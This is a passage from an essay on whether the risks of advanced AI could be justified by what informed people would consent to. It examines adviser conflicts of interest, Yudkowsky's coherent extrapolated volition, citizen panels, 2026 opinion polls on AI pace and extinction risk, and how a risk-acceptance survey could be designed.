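AI companies have the strongest claim to be well informed, because they can study unreleased models and their own test results, which outsiders often cannot. They also stand to gain more than almost anyone from the conclusion that informed people would accept the risk. A heart surgeon has a similar conflict of interest, since he knows more than his patient and may earn more if he operates. But his patient can ask a second surgeon who has nothing to gain, and she makes the final decision herself. A developer who tells us what an informed public would accept is making the public's decision as well as giving expert advice.

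Governments are accountable to voters, but they also want economic growth and may fear that a rival country will build powerful AI first. Campaigners against AI can expose risks that companies would prefer to ignore, though their organisations attract more donations when people are frightened. Safety researchers' careers depend on the danger being worth studying. Philosophers are less likely to own shares in AI companies, but they can favour assumptions that suit their theories. Someone who believes future generations matter enormously may find it obvious that any informed person would wait.

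This is a reason to check these people's claims, but it doesn't show that they are dishonest or wrong. A campaigner can be right about a danger that helps her raise money. But claims about hypothetical consent are exceptionally hard to check. Sobel suggests running the ice-cream test so that nobody, including its designer, can identify the answer they want. A company that rigged the test would also risk being found out when customers tasted the winning flavour. By contrast, anyone who asks what informed people would say about AI already knows which answer would suit them, and nobody can question the imagined people afterwards.

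We can reduce the problem by making advisers disclose their interests and by hearing from several with opposing ones. For example, Saeri and colleagues disclose that an Australian bank paid for their study and reviewed its design, but say that the bank did not influence the analysis. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a source, but not which of two honest estimates is correct.

David Estlund, who argued that some refusals are void, denies that even an adviser who knew more than everybody else and had nothing to gain would be entitled to decide for others. He calls the mistake of thinking she would be the expert/boss fallacy. A nutritionist may know exactly what her neighbour ought to eat, but she has no right to lock his fridge. Estlund does not dismiss expertise, and he defends democracy partly because it tends to make better decisions than a coin toss would. But people can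 reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and those who reject the adviser's credentials would still be subject to her decision, even if it could kill them.

### What humanity would want

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". He meant roughly what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who cared about what Fred really wanted would give him box B.

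Yudkowsky hoped this would prevent the AI's programmers from imposing their own values on everyone else and give people less reason to fight over who built it. He expected disagreement, so the AI was to act only where most people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed, and to be less confident about wishes that were confused or hard to predict. He thought it should be easier for people to block an action than to bring one about. He also considered letting a human judge look at the result and veto it.

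Yudkowsky regarded his text on coherent extrapolated volition as outdated soon after he published it, and the idea is still not widely known even among specialists. In Field's survey, 77% of the experts had at most heard of it.

Gwern notes that objections to full-information accounts may also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal. If one person's informed selves can disagree about which life is best, eight billion people's informed selves may agree about very little. A defender could answer that a superintelligence would not share a human adviser's limits and could leave alone the matters on which people disagreed. Other critics ask whose wishes should count. The philosopher Adrià Moret has argued that the AI should include animals and other sentient beings as well as humans. The extrapolation cannot settle this question, because the programmers must decide whom to include before they start.

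The main problem with justifying AI risk by consent is timing. Only an extremely capable AI could work out what all of humanity would want, and building one is the gamble people are supposed to have agreed to. If it went badly, nobody would survive to learn that humanity would have refused. Yudkowsky was proposing what a superintelligence should do once it exists, so this is not an objection to his proposal as he intended it.

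His rule about disagreement also gives little support to a defender of AI development. If blocking an action should be easier than bringing it about, a large minority of informed people who refused the risk might be enough to stop a launch.

### A hundred people chosen at random

It may be easier to inform some real people and ask them. In an online debate about whether to speed up AI development, one participant proposed a panel of 100 people chosen at random from all literate English speakers. They would spend several months questioning experts and reading, then decide how much risk of a violent AI takeover was worth accepting for faster progress. He limited the panel to English speakers just for simplicity. This would exclude about four-fifths of humanity, but organisers could use interpreters. In 2021, a "Global Assembly" of 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world met online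 to discuss climate change.

The panel would avoid some of the problems with an imagined adviser. Its members would not have to live every possible life, and they could challenge a biased expert or ask for another. They would also have ordinary jobs and families, and most would not own an AI company.

His opponent in the debate argued that a few months is too short to master the subject, and that we rightly leave vaccine policy to people with doctorates rather than to people who have spent a few months reading about vaccines online. He predicted that the panel would mostly defer to experts and let AI development continue at close to its present pace, with more rules about matters such as job losses and harm to children. He doubted that he would change his mind even if the panel called for a pause.

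The comparison with vaccines supports only part of his conclusion. Immunologists know better than a random panel whether a vaccine works, but others should also help decide whether a city fines people who refuse it. Similarly, experts should estimate the danger from AI, but they have no special knowledge of how much danger other people ought to bear. His prediction that the panel would defer to experts is more worrying for the panel's supporters, because if he is right, whoever chooses which experts it hears may also determine its verdict.

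He made a better objection when he pointed out that people think about public policy differently from their own lives. A panellist might vote for faster development because she wants her country to stay ahead of its rivals, but say no if asked whether she would stake her daughter's life on it. Someone looking for evidence of hypothetical consent would have to ask the second question, and should report how many panellists said no as well as the majority view.

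A panel of 100 is also a small sample. If 45% of the public would accept the risk after months of study, about one panel in seven would still have a majority in favour by chance. Organisers could hold several panels, varying the speakers and the order of topics. If the panels agreed, we would have fairly good evidence of what most people would say after a similar process. We would still not have the consent of anyone outside the panels, and the panels might show that a particular minority would refuse however much they learned.

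A government could instead give the panel power to make the decision. Its verdict would then matter even if another panel would have decided differently, just as a defendant cannot ignore a jury's verdict because another jury would have been more lenient. Estlund compares democratic authority to that of a jury. But the verdict's authority would come from a fair lottery, a fair hearing and the right of whoever set up the panel to do so, not from the claim that everybody else would have agreed. A panel set up by one country would also have trouble justifying its authority to the rest of the world.

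British Columbia's experience shows the difference between finding out what informed people would agree to and getting the public's consent. In 2004 the province convened an assembly of about 160 residents, nearly all chosen at random, to study its voting system for most of a year. They voted 146 to 7 to replace it. The government put their proposal to a referendum in 2005, when it won 58% of the vote but needed 60%, and again in 2009, when it won only 39%. If the assembly had discovered what informed voters would agree to, and if that agreement were as good as consent, the province could have changed its voting system without holding either referendum, or despite the results of both.

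## What do surveys show about the risks people would accept?

Unlike British Columbia's voters in both referendums, people who answer an opinion poll make no decision and give nobody permission to do anything, so their answers do not amount to public consent to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Opposition in a poll does not withdraw consent either, because most people never gave it.

Polls can still count against the claim that people would agree to the risk. If a defender of AI development says that most people already think the gamble is worthwhile, a poll can prove him wrong. If he says that they would agree once they understood the technology, their present answers matter less, but he has to explain why so many would change their minds. Researchers can test his explanation by informing some people and asking them again.

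### What Americans said in autumn 2026

Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI many times in September and October 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, so people may have been more worried than usual.

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation.

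Other polls from that month had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans. They were optimistic about what AI could do for science, and they wanted companies to slow development but not stop it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults, conducted over four days ending on 20 September. In that poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good, 13% thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

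These results count against the claim that Americans are content with the way companies are developing AI, but they are weaker evidence of how much risk Americans would accept. A passenger who thinks the bus is going too fast may be willing to ride in a slower one, and she has not told the driver what chance of a crash she would accept. People who complain about the pace may also be thinking of something other than catastrophe. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, said the speed didn't really bother her, but the worries she mentioned were about laziness and a lack of personal connection. It would be a mistake to treat her answer as a decision to accept a risk of extinction.

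A poll for the news organisation Politico came closer to asking about catastrophe. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know.

Suppose a defender claims that nine in ten Americans would let development continue if they were fully informed. Even if everyone who didn't know agreed with him, he would have only 53%. To reach 90%, he would also need to win over more than three-quarters of the 48% who want a pause. That could happen, but he would need strong evidence that those people are making a mistake that information would correct.

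The poll does not show that the 31% who wanted development to continue have accepted a substantial risk either. In the same survey, 63% said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so the 31% could all be among the other 37%, who saw a smaller risk or gave no opinion. Some of the 31% probably do think the risk is serious and worth taking, but we cannot say how many without knowing how each person answered both questions.

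### Hesitant people and loyal ones

Some people have no settled view. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought the pace was too fast, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll. But Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among those who gave a view, three-quarters thought the pace was too fast, compared with about two-thirds in the AP-NORC poll. Perhaps people who would have told Pew they were unsure tended to tell AP-NORC that the pace was about right or too slow. This is only a guess, because the polls were seven months apart, but it suggests that we should not assume undecided people secretly oppose AI.

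Party loyalty may also affect people's answers. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC found a much wider gap, with about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans saying so. President Trump spent much of that month rejecting a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. If so, their answers partly reflect whom they trust and are poor evidence of their own deep commitments.

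### What people would give up

People can say that AI is moving too fast without having to consider what they would give up to slow it down. Pollsters learn more when their questions state what caution would mean giving up, as in the polls below. These polls took place in September 2026, except for the two reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

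| Poll | Cautious option | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Develop AI slowly and get it right first time, even if breakthroughs come later | Develop it quickly to speed breakthroughs, even with mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Make sure AI is safe and responsible | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Regulate strictly because of the risks | Regulate minimally for the sake of innovation | 59% to 25% |
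| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Pause development to reduce the risks | Continue development | 48% to 31% |

Support for caution falls from 77% to 48% as the cautious option becomes more drastic, partly because some people chose neither option. Among those who did choose, 61% to 77% took the cautious side, so the majority is fairly robust, but its size depends a good deal on the wording.

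All of these questions are vague about what would be lost. Hardly anyone would say that surgeons should hurry and make mistakes, but people might answer differently if asked how long a man with a burst appendix should wait for a more careful surgeon. The phrase "delays breakthroughs" leaves out the people who may die before a breakthrough comes, and few would take "mistakes" to mean the end of humanity. Supporters and opponents of early development could each complain that the question played down what they care about most.

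People also want things that conflict. Gallup found that 79% of Americans think it is important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries, yet most would keep rules for safety and security even if development slowed. Reporting either finding without the other would be very misleading.

The defender's best evidence may be the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), in which 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, and 35.6% thought it would be irresponsible not to create it. Most people at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will let humanity push beyond its current limits (65.9%) and that it will cross boundaries people should not cross (59.4%), so at least a quarter must have agreed with both statements. Many Americans therefore do not think AI is forbidden in principle, and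 its benefits could persuade some of them that a risk is worth taking. But a person can believe that it would be irresponsible not to develop AI without believing that a 10% chance of extinction is acceptable.

### From "could eventually" to "almost certainly"

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. Other pollsters have found very different figures for extinction. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) describes a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which 60% to 65% agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival. The polling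 firm Data for Progress ran the survey with Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strict AI rules.

| What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|
| AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity (three states) | 60–65% |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (Politico) | 63% |
| AI poses at least a significant risk of destroying humanity (Politico) | 37% |
| There is a high risk of human extinction due to AI (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 33% |
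| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI (The Argument) | 27% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% |

The share of people who agree falls steadily as the statement gets stronger, as we would expect if people's views were fairly stable and pollsters were asking about different things in these seemingly contradictory polls. A campaigner can truthfully say that three in five voters see a threat to humanity's survival, as can an AI company that says two in three Americans do not see a high risk of extinction.

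None of these phrases corresponds to a probability. One person may call a 5% chance of extinction high because everyone would die, while another calls 20% moderate because extinction probably won't happen. Answers also vary widely when pollsters ask for numbers. In an earlier survey of American adults, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about 1%, but about half the population would have put it above 15%. Two people who oppose a launch may therefore be rejecting very different levels of risk.

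In the same ABC poll, people's answers depended on whose interests they had in mind. While 57% thought AI was bad for society, 50% thought it was good for them personally, so at least 7% must have thought both, and probably many more did. People who say that AI is good for them have not said that they would accept its dangers on everyone's behalf. They may also want the treatments it could bring them even if they think it is bad for society.

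### Bans on superintelligence

Many of the polls about banning superintelligence come from people who want a ban or stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute (2025), for example, commissioned a survey in which just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Someone who expects that proof next year and someone who thinks it will never come could both support such a pause, although the second person would in effect be supporting a permanent ban.

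In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported wide support for the bill to pause the most advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The bill does several things, so a voter might back it for its safety rules and give little thought to the permanent ban. Less than a week later, Politico found only 48% in favour of a pause. The first poll sampled voters and the second sampled adults in general, but the description of the bill could easily explain more of the difference than the choice of sample.

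The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters at the end of September whether companies should build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% were opposed and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system. Many opponents may have been objecting to AI that nobody could control, and some might change their minds if engineers convinced them that it was safe. The poll shows that most respondents reject the risk as they understand it, but it doesn't measure how much risk they would accept.

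For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Most policy questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it. Voters preferred compulsory safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. This fits the CBS finding that Americans want to slow AI down, not stop it. The evidence that most people want more caution is therefore much stronger than the evidence that most want a permanent ban.

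Sponsored polls do not always show more alarm than other polls, even though sponsors can choose flattering wording and withhold disappointing results. The politician Alex Bores, whom the AI industry spent heavily to defeat, launched a new organisation in September, and a poll for it questioned 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half thought AI was moving too fast, well below the 64% that AP-NORC found later that month. The voters also ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

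The same voters agreed across party lines that the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. The wording probably inflated the result, because few people like to side with billionaires. But when the Future of Life Institute used a longer list, Americans still ranked technology companies only fourth among the bodies that should determine how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientists. These answers bear on what Enoch calls sovereignty, because most people might approve of a company's plans and still object to the company deciding for them.

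### Optimism in other countries

Americans make up about 4% of the people exposed to the risk, so even perfect American polls wouldn't show what most of those people would accept. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Men and richer people were more optimistic, while women and people on lower incomes worried more about the harm AI might do.

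This is a small problem for Bostrom's argument that poorer people have more to gain from an early launch. He may be right about what they would gain, and the poorest people in Germany are much richer than most people in the world. But if he wants to say what poorer people would choose, he can't assume that they expect to share in the benefits.

People in some other countries are far more hopeful about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. A defender could fairly say that anyone who relies on American polls ignores the views of some very large populations.

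However, the question was about products and services, not about extinction. Whether someone in Jakarta finds a translation app useful reveals very little about whether they would risk their children's lives on a more powerful system. Ipsos also warns that its samples in several of these countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and in Europe, too, such people tend to be optimistic about AI. Even if better surveys found that most Indonesians would accept a risk that most Americans would refuse, it would be false to say that people in general would accept it, and a launch would expose both countries to the same danger.

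Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to learn how to get the public to demand regulation. Messages about jobs and children worked best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Their explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The poor response to messages about existential risk doesn't show that people accept the risk, just as a man who changes the subject whenever his doctor mentions cancer has not accepted the chance of dying from it. If the explanation is right, it also weakens the evidence on the other side, since people who say they oppose the risk may not have thought much about it either.

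### What happens when people learn more

Informing people before surveying them should give better evidence of what they would think if they understood the technology. In one small study, the audience at a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 answered the same survey before and after the event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

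Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that attendees' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70% after the event. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys.

The 20-point rise in the median makes the effect look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range as the estimate, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to another. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

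The people who knew least about the arguments changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about them, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The newcomers may have learned something the experts already knew, or the experts may have been better at judging the counterarguments. Because there were only ten experts, their results could also be due to chance.

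Who came to the talk affected the audience's answers far more than what they heard there. People had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before it began was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of American voters in 2023.

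Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to give higher figures after the talk. A second audience listening to an optimist such as Yann LeCun would have been a useful comparison. If that audience's estimates had fallen by six points, that would have shown that an hour with a confident speaker moves people by about six points in whichever direction the speaker argues. Respondents were asked how likely a catastrophe was, and those who raised their estimates did not say whether they had become less willing to run the risk.

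A deliberative poll is a better test. Like the proposed panel of 100, it lets randomly chosen people study a question and hear from experts, but the organisers also survey them before and after. South Korea used a similar process in 2017, when its government halted construction of two nuclear reactors and asked 471 citizens whether to finish them. In the first survey, about 37% favoured finishing the reactors, 28% favoured abandoning them and the rest were undecided. After a month of study and a three-day meeting, 59.5% were in favour and 40.5% against, and the government resumed construction.

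This gives some support to the idea that people would accept more technological risk if they understood it, but opposition also grew, and four in ten well-informed citizens still said no. The citizens were also judging a type of machine that engineers had operated for decades, so experts could tell them a good deal about its safety.

Some deliberative exercises on AI have dealt with subjects other than catastrophe. In 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked them how chatbots should behave. In 2024, a panel of 60 randomly chosen Belgians advised on European AI policy. Organisers could use similar methods to ask people about extinction risk, provided they found speakers whom both sides trusted.

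### The question a survey would have to ask

None of these surveys asked people for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for stated benefits. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people to mark on a slider how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, and later asked whether to speed up AI, keep its current pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. A woman who marked 10% and chose the current pace would seem to have accepted what she considered a 10% risk. But her answers don't show what she expects in return, or whether she would also have accepted 20%. The slider started at zero, which may have kept some estimates low.

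Health economists use a method called the standard gamble to find out what risk of death people would accept. They ask a man with severe angina to imagine a treatment that will either cure him or kill him immediately, and vary the chance of death until he can't decide whether to take it. If he would take the treatment at a 5% risk but not at 10%, his limit is somewhere in between. Health economists ask people about this limit directly, whereas Bostrom and Jones have to assume how much people value longer or richer lives before they can calculate an acceptable risk.

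A survey about AI could offer everyone the same benefits, such as cures for most cancers and 20 more years of healthy life. It would have to say who would get them, how soon, and what would happen if the AI weren't launched, including how likely humanity would be to survive. It should also let people choose to wait, because someone who refuses to launch today may be happy to launch in ten years.

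Researchers could then assign each person one level of risk at random, for example 1 in 1,000, 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and ask whether she would accept it. This avoids making people invent a number. With 500 people at each level, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Suppose 70% accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000, 55% accepted 1% and 25% accepted 10%. The typical person's limit would be between 1% and 10%, but 30% would have refused even a risk of 1 in 1,000.

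People are bad at distinguishing small probabilities, so their answers might not mean much. In 1999 James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed studies of what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, and found that the amounts usually rose much less than in proportion to the reduction. If as many people accepted a 10% risk of extinction as a 1% risk, the researchers would have measured a general feeling about AI rather than the level of risk people would accept. Pictures can help, such as a grid of 1,000 squares with the number coloured in to match the risk. Half the participants should see the chance of survival and half the chance of death, since the lung cancer experiment showed how much this can affect the answers.

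The survey would also have to distinguish objections to the risk itself from objections to who bears it or who imposes it. Some people might accept a 5% risk for themselves but not for their children, or from an elected government but not from a company, so the researchers would need to ask about each case separately. They could ask an AI company and a group that opposes it to agree on the wording beforehand, and repeat the survey a few weeks later to see whether people stood by their answers. They would need samples from many countries, including people who do not use the internet.

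Finally, researchers would have to decide what to do with people who refuse every risk, however small. Economists who ask what people would pay for cleaner rivers often remove "protest answers" from those who object to paying at all, because such answers don't reveal what the river is worth to them. Excluding refusals here would be a serious mistake. A woman who would accept a 5% risk in an operation she had chosen, but refuses a one-in-a-million risk from a company that never asked her, may fully understand the odds. Leaving her out would make the public look more willing to accept the risk than it is.
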